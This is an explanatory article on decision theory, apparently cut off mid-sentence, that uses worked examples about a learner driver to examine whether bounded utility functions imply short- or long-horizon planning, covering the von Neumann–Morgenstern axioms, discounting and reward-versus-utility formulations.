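# Bounded utility functions and how far ahead an agent plans

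## What are bounded utility, myopic choice and long-horizon choice?

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes an agent prefers. An agent is anyone or anything that deliberates and acts, usually a person. A utility function is bounded when all of its numbers lie between a fixed minimum and a fixed maximum. An agent with a bounded function may always be able to imagine something better than what it has, but nothing can be better by more than a fixed amount. The definition of a bound does not mention time, so it does not by itself settle whether such an agent will take the best immediate result or work towards results many steps away. Answering that question requires distinguishing how good a situation is in itself from how good the things it leads to are.

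### States, actions and histories

Suppose Ruth has a driving test tomorrow and is free this evening. She can watch a film or practise driving for an hour.

A state is a complete description of the situation at one time, including how tired Ruth is, how well she drives and when the test takes place. An action is something she can do in a state, and it leads, partly by chance, to a successor state, which is the situation at the next time. If Ruth watches the film, the successor state is one in which she is rested but drives no better than before. If she practises, she has a 0.8 probability of ending the evening tired but sharper, and a 0.2 probability of scraping a kerb and ending it tired and rattled. A history is the whole sequence of states and actions from start to end, such as free evening, practice, tired but sharper, test, licence.

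A lottery is a set of outcomes with a probability for each. Practice is a lottery over two successor states, and the film is a lottery in which a single state has probability 1. An outcome can be a state or an entire history, and the mathematics of lotteries is the same for both.

Suppose Ruth assigns a utility of 1 to tomorrow's states if she has a licence and 0 if she does not. Her utilities for the states she might be in tonight, and her chances of passing tomorrow from each, are as follows.

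| State at the end of tonight | Utility | Chance of passing tomorrow |
|---|---|---|
| Rested, driving no better | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Tired but sharper | 0.3 | 0.8 |
| Tired and rattled | 0.1 | 0.3 |

The expected utility of a lottery is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. An agent makes a myopic choice when it takes the action whose immediate successor state has the highest expected utility, ignoring anything that follows. For tonight's successor states, the film has an expected utility of 0.5 and practice has 0.8 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.26, so Ruth's myopic choice is the film.

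An agent makes a long-horizon choice when it picks an action for its effects over many later periods. Looking even one day further ahead changes which option is better for Ruth. Her chance of a licence is 0.4 after the film and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.7 after practice, so if tomorrow's state is what she cares about, she should practise.

### The four axioms

Most contemporary decision theorists treat utilities, such as the numbers in the table, as measures of preference, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, though some classical utilitarians understood utility as a measure of pleasure. The standard account of how preferences yield numbers comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who in 1944 asked under what conditions an agent's preferences among lotteries amount to maximising expected utility.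 The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) states these conditions as four axioms.

Completeness requires that, for any two lotteries, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. This is easy to accept for investment portfolios but harder for a choice between, say, two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty.

Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. The usual defence of transitivity is the money pump. Suppose an agent finds B at least as good as A and C at least as good as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. If it starts with A, it will swap A for B, swap B for C, and then pay a little to swap C for A. It now has A again but less money, and the cycle can repeat.

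Continuity concerns three outcomes ranked by preference. Suppose the worst is that Ruth fails her test, the best is that she passes, and the middle one is that the examiner falls ill and the test moves to next month. Continuity requires some probability of passing at which Ruth is indifferent between a certain postponement and a gamble between passing and failing. Many people resist this when the worst outcome is death and the best is a gain of ten dollars. But the same people would cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill, as the *Decision Theory* entry points out, even though crossing carries a very small chance of death. The mathematician Peter Fishburn acknowledges in *Nonlinear Preference and Utility Theory* (1988) that continuity owes more to the structure of the real numbers than to any intuitive notion of rationality, though he also finds some common sense in it.

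Independence requires that a common element should not affect a comparison. If B is at least as good as A, then a lottery that gives B with some probability and C otherwise is at least as good as one that gives A with that same probability and C otherwise. In the abstract this seems hard to deny, but the French economist Maurice Allais found in the early 1950s that people often violate it. In one version of his example an organiser draws one of a hundred tickets. People first choose between

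- $2,400 whatever the ticket, and
- nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34, and $2,400 on tickets 35 to 100.

Then they face the same pair again, except that tickets 35 to 100 now pay nothing under either option. Many people take the certain $2,400 in the first choice and the chance of $2,500 in the second. Within each choice, tickets 35 to 100 pay the same under both options, so by the independence axiom they should not affect which option a person prefers. No utility function allows both preferences to maximise expected utility. Some theorists conclude that people are making a mistake, others that the axiom is too strict.

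What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved can be put briefly. Given a finite set of outcomes and all the lotteries over them, an agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that the agent always ranks lotteries by

EU(L) = p₁u(o₁) + p₂u(o₂) + … + pₖu(oₖ),

where o₁ to oₖ are the outcomes of lottery L and p₁ to pₖ their probabilities. Fishburn proves a more general version from a slightly different set of axioms.

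We can construct u by hand. The worst outcome gets a utility of 0 and the best gets 1. For any other outcome, the agent compares having it for certain with a gamble between the best and worst outcomes. The outcome's utility is the probability of the best outcome at which the agent is indifferent between the two. If Ruth is indifferent between a postponed test and a gamble with a three-quarters chance of passing, the postponement has a utility of 0.75. These numbers record preferences she already has. The procedure doesn't specify what the outcomes are or when they occur, which will matter for the question of horizon.

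### What the numbers mean

The choice of 0 and 1 as endpoints was arbitrary. The theorem accordingly fixes u only up to a positive affine transformation, which multiplies all utilities by one positive number a and adds a constant b:

u′ = a·u + b, with a > 0.

With a = 4 and b = 1, for example, Ruth's scale runs from 1 to 5. The film's expected utility rises from 0.5 to 3 and practice's rises from 0.26 to 2.04, so the film is still ahead. Rescaling with a positive a keeps any two lotteries in the same order, because probabilities sum to 1 and the expected value of a·u + b is therefore a times the expected value of u, plus b.

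Conversely, if two utility functions rank all lotteries alike, one is a stretched and shifted copy of the other. Fishburn gives a short proof. Given two outcomes that differ in utility and any third, one of the three lies between the other two, or level with one of them, so it is exactly as good as a gamble between those two with some probability λ. Both functions give the same λ because they rank all lotteries alike. The third outcome therefore sits at the same position relative to the first two on both scales.

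A transformation that keeps outcomes in the same order can still change which choice has the highest expected utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows this with a walker who must decide whether to take an umbrella when the probability of rain is 0.6. With utilities of 10 for being dry and unencumbered, 5 for being dry with an umbrella to carry, and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. Changing the utilities to 8, 4 and 2 keeps the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella now has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4, so the walker should leave it. The choice depends on the relative sizes of the gaps between the utilities, which an affine transformation preserves.

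### Bounded, bounded above, unbounded

A bounded utility function has both a lower and an upper limit. "Bounded above" means that only the upper limit exists. An unbounded function lacks at least one of these limits, nearly always the upper one in discussions of large prizes.

Let n be the number of trips Ruth makes in her car over her life, where n is at least 1. The function 1 − 1/n gives 0 for one trip, 0.5 for two, 0.9 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. It is bounded because its values are never below 0 and never reach 1. One more trip is always an improvement, so there is no best outcome. But the improvements shrink quickly, and after a hundred trips, all further trips together would add less than 0.01.

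Let W be Ruth's wealth, which can be any positive amount. The function −1/W rises towards 0 as she gets richer and falls without limit as her wealth approaches zero, so it is bounded above but not below. If her wealth could never drop below one unit, the same function would range from −1 to just under 0 and would be bounded. Whether a function is bounded therefore depends on both its formula and the range of outcomes it covers. The function W has no upper bound, because each extra unit of money adds as much as the one before.

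Any bounded function can be moved onto the scale from 0 to 1. If its lower limit is m and its upper limit is M, with M greater than m, the rescaled function is

u* = (u − m) / (M − m).

This is a positive affine transformation, with a = 1/(M − m) and b = −m/(M − m), so it leaves every expected-utility choice unchanged. The size of the maximum therefore has no significance by itself. A utility function with a maximum of ten and one with a maximum of a billion may describe the same agent.

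No affine transformation turns an unbounded function into a bounded one, however. One can squash W into 1 − 1/W, which keeps all levels of wealth in order, but the agent then chooses differently. Offer it a certain 2 units of wealth or an even chance of 1 or 4. By W the gamble is better, 2.5 against 2. By 1 − 1/W the certain amount is better, 0.5 against 0.375. (When there are only finitely many outcomes the function is bounded automatically, and whether the axioms demand a bound in other cases is a separate matter.)

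### Reward, discounting and the value of a state

So far Ruth has judged her options by tonight's state or by tomorrow's. To take account of both, she needs a way to calculate the worth of a history from its parts. The usual way is to assign each period a number, called its reward, and add up the rewards, often giving later ones less weight. The discount factor, written γ, is the weight of one period's reward relative to the same reward one period earlier. It lies between 0 and 1. A reward two periods away counts γ² times as much as it would now, a reward three periods away γ³ times as much, and so on. If γ is 0, only the first period counts.

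Suppose that Ruth's reward in each period is the utility of her state in that period, that γ is 0.9, and that she looks no further than tomorrow. The film has an expected value of 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.86. Practice has a slightly higher expected value of 0.26 + 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.89.

The value of a state is the same sum, taken in expectation from that state on, assuming the best later choices. Being rested but no better at driving has a value of 0.86. Being tired but sharper has a value of 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1.02, which can exceed 1 because it is a sum of rewards, even though no single reward does. Being rested therefore has the higher utility but the lower value. Much of the confusion about bounded utility comes from mixing up these two quantities.

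*Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto's textbook on how agents learn from rewards, has an example in which the immediate reward gives no guidance. A car must get up a hill, but gravity is too strong for its engine. The reward is −1 at every time step until the car reaches the goal, with no discounting, so the immediate reward is the same whether the driver goes forward, reverses or does nothing. The states differ only in value, which depends on how much longer the car will take to reach the goal from each one.

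### Two things called myopia

An agent's planning horizon is how far ahead it looks when it decides what to do. *Planning Horizon*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, gives the example of a dog that turns round and runs when its owner calls. The dog acts for a reward in the near future, but plausibly not for one months away, whereas people work now for a holiday next year. Some agents plan for a fixed number of stages, like a doctor who has time for one test and then one treatment. Others plan until they reach a goal, however long that takes, or plan to go on forever. The textbook calls an agent that looks only one step ahead "greedy or myopic".

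Ruth could fit that description for two different reasons. She may not care about tomorrow, or she may want the licence badly but be too tired to work through the possibilities, and so pick whatever will make for the nicer evening. In both cases she watches the film. If a friend works out the odds for her, 0.7 against 0.4, the tired Ruth will change her mind, but the Ruth who doesn't care about tomorrow will agree with the arithmetic and keep watching.

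Her myopia comes from her preferences, while the tired Ruth's comes from how she calculates. An agent can calculate only one step ahead and still choose for the long run if it already knows the values of the successor states, because those values include the later consequences. Ruth can compare 0.86 with 0.89 without thinking about the test at all. Sutton and Barto's book treats computing such values as an intermediate step in all efficient methods for sequential decisions.

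A bound on utility is a feature of an agent's preferences, so the relevant kind of myopia is also in its preferences. An agent that cares about the distant future may still fail to plan for it because it lacks the time or ability, but its utility function doesn't cause that failure.

### Two opposed intuitions

When people first hear of an agent whose utility has an upper bound, they tend to jump to one of two conclusions about how far ahead it plans.

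One argument is that a ceiling on utility removes the reason to plan far ahead. If Ruth's utility can't exceed 1 and her present situation is already at 0.99, the future can improve on it by at most 0.01. It seems odd to give up a pleasant evening, let alone a decade, for so little. For an agent without a ceiling, some possible future prize would always be large enough to justify the sacrifice.

The other view is that the ceiling makes long-run success the only thing worth securing. If extra gains soon count for almost nothing, the agent has little use for a windfall today. Its expected utility still depends heavily on the probability of ending up near the top of the scale rather than near the bottom, and patient preparation over many periods may be the best way to raise that probability. On this view, if Ruth's utility function were bounded, she would skip the film, practise every evening,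 and check the brakes.

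## Does von Neumann–Morgenstern reasoning say how far ahead to look?

The four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not determine whether an agent looks ahead at all. They restrict how it may rank lotteries over outcomes, but whoever applies them has to decide what the outcomes are. The two intuitions differ about how a ceiling on utility affects planning, but both assume that an agent maximising expected utility looks ahead.

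### What counts as an outcome

Ruth's outcomes could be the states she might be in at the end of tonight, in which case she should watch the film (0.5 against 0.26). They could be the states she might be in at the very end, with or without a licence, in which case she should practise. Or each outcome could be a whole history, so that a licence after a pleasant evening and a licence after a tiring one have different utilities. The theorem applies in the same way to all three and gives no reason to pick one over another. A designer could even define outcomes in terms of an agent's own output.

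When von Neumann and Morgenstern constructed their utility numbers, they treated all events as if they happened at one moment, which avoided the problem of preferences between different periods. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh (2022) recount in *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory of games applied preferences to entire plays of a game. Later game theorists often attach utility to the final state alone, assuming that the game ends and that its last position decides the result. That works for chess or freestyle swimming, but not for diving or figure skating, where the judges score the whole performance, or for a process that may never end.

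### A plan as a lottery over histories

Suppose Ruth must also decide tomorrow morning whether to sit the test or postpone it for a month. Her utilities now attach to whole histories, but to keep the example small, they depend only on how she spends the evening and what happens with the test.

| Evening | Passes | Fails | Postpones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Practice | 0.9 | 0 | 0.4 |

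Her chances of passing are the same as before: 0.4 if she wakes up rested, 0.8 if sharper and 0.3 if rattled.

A plan specifies an action for every situation she might reach. One plan is to practise, then sit the test if she ends up sharper and postpone it if rattled. Practice leaves her sharper with probability 0.8, and she then passes with probability 0.8, so she practises and passes with probability 0.64, practises and fails with 0.16, and practises and postpones with 0.2. The plan is therefore an ordinary lottery over histories, and its expected utility is 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.656.

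Ruth has six plans altogether, and she could work out this number for each. Backward induction is quicker. It starts from the last decision and works back to the first:

- If she wakes up rested, sitting the test is worth 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.46 and postponing is worth 0.5, so she would postpone.
- If she wakes up sharper, sitting is worth 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 and postponing 0.4, so she would sit it.
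- If she wakes up rattled, sitting is worth 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 and postponing 0.4, so she would postpone.

She can now replace each morning with the number for its best action, which turns tonight's choice into a one-step problem. The film is worth 0.5 and practice is worth 0.8 × 0.72 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.656, so she practises.

This procedure relies on the independence axiom. When Ruth decides tonight what she would do if she woke up sharper, the possibility of waking up rattled is common to both options, so it should not affect the comparison. If she does wake up sharper, she will therefore still want to sit the test. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) calls this property sequential consistency and notes that it follows from independence. The paper contrasts it with a person who prefers $110 in 101 days to $100 in 100 days, but takes the $100 once the hundredth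 day arrives. *Utility-Based Utility* (Cass, 2008) considers it a major virtue of von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities that people later carry out their plans, provided they have perfect foresight about the economic quantities that matter to them.

Treating a plan as a lottery over histories leaves out the time at which uncertainty resolves. Two plans can lead to the same events with the same probabilities and differ only in how soon Ruth learns the result, and she may care about that. The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus introduced "temporal lotteries", which keep track of this timing. Pope has serious objections to the utility theory they built on this idea but still calls the structure path-breaking.

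### Why a myopic agent breaks no axiom

Now suppose Ruth ranks lotteries only by the states she might be in at the end of tonight, and so watches the film. Her preferences satisfy all four axioms. She can compare any two lotteries because each has an expected utility, and her preferences never run in a circle because she ranks lotteries by that number. For any state ranked between two others, some gamble between those two is exactly as good. Mixing the same third lottery into two options with the same probability leaves their order unchanged.

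Even if outcomes are whole histories, the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms do not specify how far ahead an agent should look. We can give each history the utility of its first successor state and ignore the rest. This utility function is strange, but the axioms permit it. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh point out that the four axioms alone allow any ordering of the histories.

If outcomes are histories, however, "practise" is not yet a lottery, because it has no definite probability of ending in a licence until Ruth settles whether she will sit the test. To compare practice with the film, she has to say what she would do tomorrow in each case, and if her utilities are those in the table, the axioms require her to practise. She can't defend the film by saying that tonight will be nicer, since the table already includes that. So the axioms make an agent's first choice depend on later choices to whatever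 extent the agent's utilities depend on what happens later, and the myopic Ruth can ignore tomorrow's choice only because her utilities don't depend on what happens after tonight.

She will probably not stay indifferent to tomorrow. The next day, she will rank her options by the state they lead to next, so her ranking of histories changes from day to day. Each day's ranking satisfies the four axioms, which apply to only one ranking at a time. An objection to the sequence of rankings therefore needs a further premise.

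### Why the utilities of separate choices cannot simply be added

*Remarks on Utility in Repeated Bets* (Megiddo, 2023) shows that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem doesn't supply the usual sum of rewards, in which an agent finds its utility for each period separately and adds up the results.

His example is a choice between $400 for certain and a coin flip that pays $1,000 or nothing. Let α be the agent's utility for $400, on a scale where nothing has a utility of 0 and $1,000 has a utility of 1. The coin flip has a utility of 0.5, so the agent takes the $400 if α is above 0.5. Now offer it the same choice n times. If it adds up its single-bet utilities, then taking the certain payment k times and the coin flip n − k times is worth

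αk + ½(n − k).

When α is above 0.5, this is largest if the agent takes the $400 every time, whether n is 1 or 1,000. But many coin flips together are much less risky than one. A hundred flips pay $50,000 on average, with a standard deviation of $5,000, and have about a 97% chance of paying more than the $40,000 from a hundred certain payments.

Megiddo goes too far in concluding that, with enough bets, the agent must prefer the coin flips. If its utility for total winnings of x dollars is 1 − e^(−x/500), which is bounded between 0 and 1, it takes the $400 every time, however many bets there are. Megiddo's claim that utilities do not add up still holds, because one agent for whom they don't is enough to show it, and he works through such a case.

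Suppose an agent's utility for total winnings of $x is ln(1 + x), and it faces two bets in a row. The utility of $400 is 5.994 and that of $1,000 is 6.909, so in a single bet the agent takes the $400. Taking it twice brings $800, which has a utility of 6.686. Adding the two single-bet utilities instead gives 11.99, which is the utility of $160,800.

Megiddo replaces the second bet's utility with a conditional utility, which is the amount the second payment adds given the first:

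U(r₂ | r₁) = u(r₁ + r₂) − u(r₁).

After a first payment of $400, another $400 adds 0.692 to the agent's utility and $1,000 would add 1.251. Half of 1.251 is less than 0.692, so the agent takes the certain payment again. After winning $1,000, another $400 adds only 0.336 and another $1,000 would add 0.693. Half of 0.693 is about 0.347, so the agent now slightly prefers the coin flip.

Backward induction gives the first choice. If the agent flips the coin first and loses, it will then take the $400, for a utility of 5.994. If it wins, it will flip again, for an expected utility of 7.255. The average is 6.624, which is less than the 6.686 it gets by taking the $400 both times, so it should do that. Its first choice is the same as it would be in a single bet. With a large number of bets, however, Megiddo's approximation for the same utility function favours the coin flip throughout. Conditional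 utility is independent of earlier winnings only when utility is proportional to money, in which case the agent can treat every bet as the only one.

The utility of a history can still be a sum. In Ruth's table, the film adds 0.1 whatever happens with the test, so the utility of each of her histories is a sum of two parts. The four axioms would also have allowed her evening and her test to interact in her preferences. Megiddo's agent has preferences that interact, since it cares about the total amount of money, and money already won makes further money less valuable.

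### What has to be added to get a sum of rewards

Any utility function over histories can trivially be written as a sum of rewards, one for each step. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the utility of the history including that step minus the utility of the history before it. These rewards add up to the last utility minus the first, because the utilities in between cancel. Megiddo's conditional utility is a reward of this kind. But the reward for a step can depend on everything that happened before it, so computing it may require a complete memory of the past.

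For a reward that depends only on the present step (the state, the action and the successor state), the agent's preferences need more structure. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add an axiom they call memorylessness: the agent's ranking of the possible futures from a state does not depend on how it got there. They prove that the utility of a history then has the form

u(first step, then the rest) = r + m · u(the rest),

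where r is a reward and m a positive multiplier, and both depend only on the first step. The proof uses the uniqueness of utility up to a positive affine transformation. Memorylessness implies that the agent ranks all lotteries over the rest of the history in the same way whether or not the first step comes before them. The two utility functions must therefore be stretched and shifted copies of each other. The stretch is m and the shift is r.

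The multiplier looks like a discount factor, but it need not have anything to do with time. Take the agent with utility 1 − e^(−x/500) for its total winnings. If it wins x and then y, its utility is

(1 − e^(−x/500)) + e^(−x/500) · (1 − e^(−y/500)).

A first payment of $400 therefore has a reward of 0.551 and a multiplier of 0.449. This agent gives less weight to later winnings because the first payment has brought it closer to its maximum utility. It isn't impatient, since winning y first and x second would give it the same utility.

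The agent with logarithmic utility violates memorylessness if the state doesn't record its winnings, because it flips the coin in the second bet after winning $1,000 but not after receiving $400. That seems a sensible way to behave, so memorylessness doesn't seem to be a requirement of rationality. It is mostly a choice about how much to include in the state. Once the state includes the agent's winnings, the two situations are different states and the violation disappears. The axiom's requirement that m be positive is more substantive. It means that no step can make an agent stop caring about what follows, unless the agent was already indifferent between all the possible continuations.

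*Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) derives a similar equation in a different way. Pitis defines outcomes as pairs of a starting state and a plan to follow from it. He doesn't use completed histories because they leave out dangers the agent faced but happened to escape. He assumes that preferences over these pairs do not depend on the time or the past, and shows how to make this true by including enough of the past in the state. He then adds three axioms to the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms.

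The first makes the agent indifferent between two plans that would produce the same process from a given state, even if they prescribe different actions for situations that will never arise. This is close to a definition of what a plan is for, and few people would object to it.

The second is dynamic consistency, which requires the agent to rank two plans for the period after an action the same way just before it acts and just after. Pitis thinks we should demand this of a rational agent, and it is the axiom that the myopic Ruth violates. Tonight she is indifferent between all plans for tomorrow morning, but tomorrow she won't be. She would give up her right to sit the test for a slightly softer cushion tonight, and tomorrow she might pay a lot to get it back. One could reply that her preferences have simply changed and that tonight's Ruth owes nothing to tomorrow's, and the four original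 axioms give no grounds for rejecting that reply. Dynamic consistency rules out her preferences, but only for someone who already accepts the axiom. I think it is the most plausible requirement of rationality among the axioms in this group.

The third axiom, horizon continuity, concerns processes that never end. If an agent follows one plan for n steps and then switches to another, the utility must approach that of never switching as n grows. This is a mild form of impatience, better seen as a modelling choice. It excludes any agent that cares about something no finite number of steps can settle.

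From these axioms Pitis derives

U(s, a, then the plan) = R(s, a) + Γ(s, a) · E[U(s′, the plan)],

where s is the state, a the action, s′ the successor state and E the expected value. Γ plays the part of a discount factor, but it can vary with the state and the action, and it can exceed 1 for a time as long as the agent discounts in the long run. A value above 1 means that the differences between later plans matter more with this step in front of them than they would without it. Epstein's theorem, by contrast, keeps the factor at or below 1 by assuming bounded utility over arbitrary histories. Pitis objects that some of those histories are impossible. A chess player has no need of a preference about making the same opening pawn move again and again.

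Pitis illustrates the need for a varying discount factor with a walker who follows a cliff forever along one of three paths. Staying on the low path has a utility of 100, the middle path 0 and the high path 50. The walker can jump down a level but can't climb back up. Pitis also assigns utilities to four routes that include jumps. Nothing about these utilities seems irrational, but no constant discount factor below 1 fits the whole set. With a factor of 0.9, for example, the rewards that fit the other routes give the low path −30 and the middle path −20, which wrongly ranks the low path below the middle one.

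A constant discount factor can still reproduce the walker's best behaviour. For any γ from 0 up to but not including 1, Pitis constructs a reward function under which the best plan stays best and keeps its utility. If γ is 0, the reward for an action is the utility of taking it and then acting optimally forever. For Ruth, that is 0.656 for practice and 0.5 for the film, so an agent that looked only at the immediate reward would practise. We can therefore tell little from a discount factor about how far-sighted an agent's choices are unless we also know what its rewards measure. The match holds only for optimal behaviour, and the constructed rewards may rank inferior plans in the wrong order.

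Bowling and colleagues add an axiom called temporal γ-indifference. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two histories happens, one much better than the other, and an extra step is put in front of one of them. When γ is 1, the axiom requires the agent not to mind which history gets the extra step, even though the step may delay the better one. For other values of γ, the axiom requires that putting the same step in front of both histories multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ. The utility of a history is then the reward for its first step plus γ times the utility of the rest, where γ can vary from step to step but must lie between 0 and 1.

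Here γ may be 0, so an agent that cares only about the first step satisfies the axiom. Bowling and colleagues state that their axiom is equivalent to memorylessness if γ can be any number from 0 upwards. But their proof assumes that γ is positive, and the equivalence fails at 0, where the agent becomes indifferent between futures it would otherwise rank. They present their axioms as the conditions under which one can express a goal as a sum of rewards, and they take no position on whether all goals meet them. The axiom takes γ as given, and setting γ to 0 or 1 already fixes the horizon, so the axiom can't serve as an argument for any particular horizon.

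Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh get a plain sum by strengthening memorylessness to an axiom they call additivity. Under this axiom, exchanging one past for another within part of a lottery doesn't affect the agent's ranking, and the multiplier m must equal 1. They admit that the axiom is hard to interpret directly, but one consequence is that an agent can optimise each part of a history separately and ignore the parts already fixed. A plain sum still allows discounting, because a 10% chance that the process ends after each step has the same effect as a discount factor of 0.9.

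The strongest of these axioms, path-obliviousness, makes any two histories with the same start and the same end equally good. A history's utility is then a number assigned to its last state minus a number assigned to its first. Whether to adopt either axiom depends on the task. For example, it seems rational for a diver to care about the dive as well as the landing.

### Utility functions and reward functions

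The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong compares two ways of describing an agent's aims in *Utility versus Reward function*. He defines reward for each step, where it can depend on the whole history so far, and utility over complete worlds, which include everything the agent ever does and observes.

Reward functions and utility functions are equivalent if the agent knows how many steps it will take. Adding up the rewards along a history gives a utility function that leads to the same choices. A utility function can also be converted, in many ways, into rewards that lead to the same choices. A designer can add a reward at one step and subtract it at a later one without changing what the agent does, so large early rewards don't show that the agent has a short horizon. The equivalence assumes that the agent calculates every probability exactly. In practice, Armstrong suggests, utility functions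 are most useful when we know which final results we want, and reward functions when we know which local moves are best.

With an endless future, every bounded reward function with discounting corresponds to a bounded utility function, but Armstrong argues that the reverse is not always true. His counterexample is an agent with two actions, whose utility is 1 if it takes the first action forever and 0 if it ever takes the second. He constructs rewards from the utility the agent can expect at each point if it follows some fixed plan from then on. If that plan is certain to include the second action eventually, the expected utility is always 0, and so is every reward. The rewards then give the agent no reason to prefer the first action, although taking it forever would yield the maximum utility.

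The example shows only that this construction can fail, not that every reward function would. Suppose the agent receives nothing for the first action and a penalty of 1/γᵗ the first time it takes the second action, where t is the number of periods that have passed. After discounting, the penalty is always 1, so the agent's choices match the original utility function. But before discounting, the penalties grow without limit as t increases, which agrees with Armstrong's other warning, that a bounded utility function may correspond only to unbounded rewards.

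Armstrong's agent also violates Pitis's horizon continuity. Taking the first action a million times and then switching to the second is worth 0, the same as switching immediately. The agent's utility function is bounded, since it has only two values, but the agent's later choices still determine which value it gets, no matter how long it has kept taking the first action.

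## Can one bounded utility function support both short-sighted and far-sighted choice?

An agent with one bounded utility function over states can either take the best immediate result or give it up for a better future, depending on how it combines the utilities of those states over time.

Ruth wants to drive for a living. She can become a courier (action A), which has a utility of 0.6 every year. Or she can train as a driving instructor (action B), which has a utility of 0.2 for the year of training and 1 for every year in the job. To keep the arithmetic simple, we assume both jobs last forever.

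If Ruth ranks the actions by the next state, she becomes a courier, since 0.6 is more than 0.2. If she ranks them by the state after two periods, she trains, since 1 is more than 0.6. She also trains if she ranks them by the long-run average, which is the number that the average utility over the first n years approaches as n grows. For the courier job, this is 0.6. For the training, the average over n years is 1 − 0.8/n, which equals the courier job's average after two years, exceeds it from the third year on, and approaches 1.

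The fourth method is the discounted sum. A utility of 0.6 every year adds up to 0.6 + 0.6γ + 0.6γ² + …, or 0.6/(1 − γ). Multiplying by 1 − γ normalises the sum, so that a constant 0.6 is worth 0.6 again. The first year then has a weight of 1 − γ and all later years together have a weight of γ. Action A is worth 0.6, and action B is worth

(1 − γ) × 0.2 + γ × 1 = 0.2 + 0.8γ.

Training is better when γ exceeds 0.5.

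| Ranking by | A (courier) | B (training) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next state | 0.6 | 0.2 | A |
| State after two periods | 0.6 | 1 | B |
| Long-run average | 0.6 | 1 | B |
| Normalised discounted sum, γ = 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.44 | A |
| Normalised discounted sum, γ = 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.92 | B |

All the numbers in the table lie between 0 and 1. So even if we treat them as utilities of whole histories, Ruth's utility function is bounded whichever row she uses, and knowing this doesn't tell us which job she will take.

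### What moves the threshold

Let a be the utility of the courier job, b that of the training year and c that of the instructor's job. The discount factor at which Ruth is indifferent is

γ* = (a − b) / (c − b).

A positive affine transformation leaves this ratio alone. If we multiply the utilities by 1,000 and add 7, they become 607, 207 and 1,007, and the threshold is still 400/800 = 0.5. (This relies on both histories having the same length. Recall the car that gets −1 for each step until it is up the hill. If we add 2 to the reward for every step, the driver does best by never arriving.)

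Other transformations do move the threshold. Taking square roots changes the three utilities to about 0.77, 0.45 and 1. The training year now gives Ruth 0.33 less utility than the courier job, and each later year gives her only 0.23 more, so the threshold rises to about 0.59. Squaring the original utilities gives 0.36, 0.04 and 1. The training year then gives her 0.32 less than the courier job, and each later year gives her 0.64 more, so the threshold falls to 1/3. Both transformations keep the states in the same order and map the interval from 0 to 1 onto itself, so the threshold moves because of the curvature and not the bound.

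We can get any threshold between 0 and 1 by moving the courier job's utility between those of the other two states. If its utility is 0.99, the threshold is 0.9875. Utilities of 99, 20 and 100 on a scale with no ceiling give the same threshold. So although the result fits the intuition that an agent near its ceiling has little reason to make sacrifices, it doesn't depend on a ceiling. Ruth is reluctant to train because the courier job is almost as good as the best job she can get, whether or not something far better is conceivable.

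Capping her utility can still change her choice. If her utility was originally unbounded, a cap at 1 changes nothing, because she can't reach any state with utility above 1. A cap at 0.8 lowers the utility of the instructor's job to 0.8 and raises the threshold discount factor to 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. A cap at 0.6 makes the two jobs equally good, and then no discount factor below 1 justifies the training. The cap affects her choice by shrinking the utility differences between states she can reach, which a smoothly curved, unbounded function could also do.

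The threshold γ* is also the indifference probability that the continuity axiom requires. The first year has a weight of 1 − γ and the later years together have a weight of γ, so comparing A with B is arithmetically the same as comparing a guaranteed utility of 0.6 with a gamble that gives 1 with probability γ and 0.2 otherwise. If Ruth becomes more cautious about gambles over these three states, she also becomes less willing to accept a bad year for the sake of better ones. This connection comes from using the same utilities for gambles and for years, which an agent need not do.

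A discount factor is also hard to interpret unless we know how long a period is. If the training takes five years, γ⁵ has to exceed 0.5, so the annual threshold rises to about 0.87. If it takes one year but Ruth counts in months, γ¹² has to exceed 0.5, so the monthly threshold is about 0.944, which represents the same patience as an annual threshold of 0.5.

### When the better future is uncertain

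Now suppose that only 70% of trainees qualify. With probability 0.7 Ruth becomes an instructor after the training year, and otherwise she ends up in a state with a utility of 0 forever. Training is then worth

(1 − γ) × 0.2 + γ × 0.7 = 0.2 + 0.5γ,

which exceeds 0.6 only if γ is above 0.8.

If Ruth's chance of qualifying is 0.6, training is worth 0.2 + 0.4γ, which is less than the 0.6 that courier work is worth for every γ below 1. She should therefore become a courier however patient she is, as long as she discounts at all. An observer who sees her take the better immediate result can't conclude that she is short-sighted. The two actions are equally good by the long-run average, because it ignores the bad first year. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (Grand-Clément and Petrik, 2023) makes the general point that such averages ignore any reward an agent collects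 in a finite time.

Boone (2023), in *When do discounted-optimal policies also optimize the gain?*, gives a general formula that explains these thresholds. A policy is a rule that specifies an action for each state. Each policy has a long-run average and a bias, which is the total amount by which its rewards run above or below that average along the way. Boone proves that any policy that is optimal for a discount factor γ also has the highest long-run average if γ is greater than

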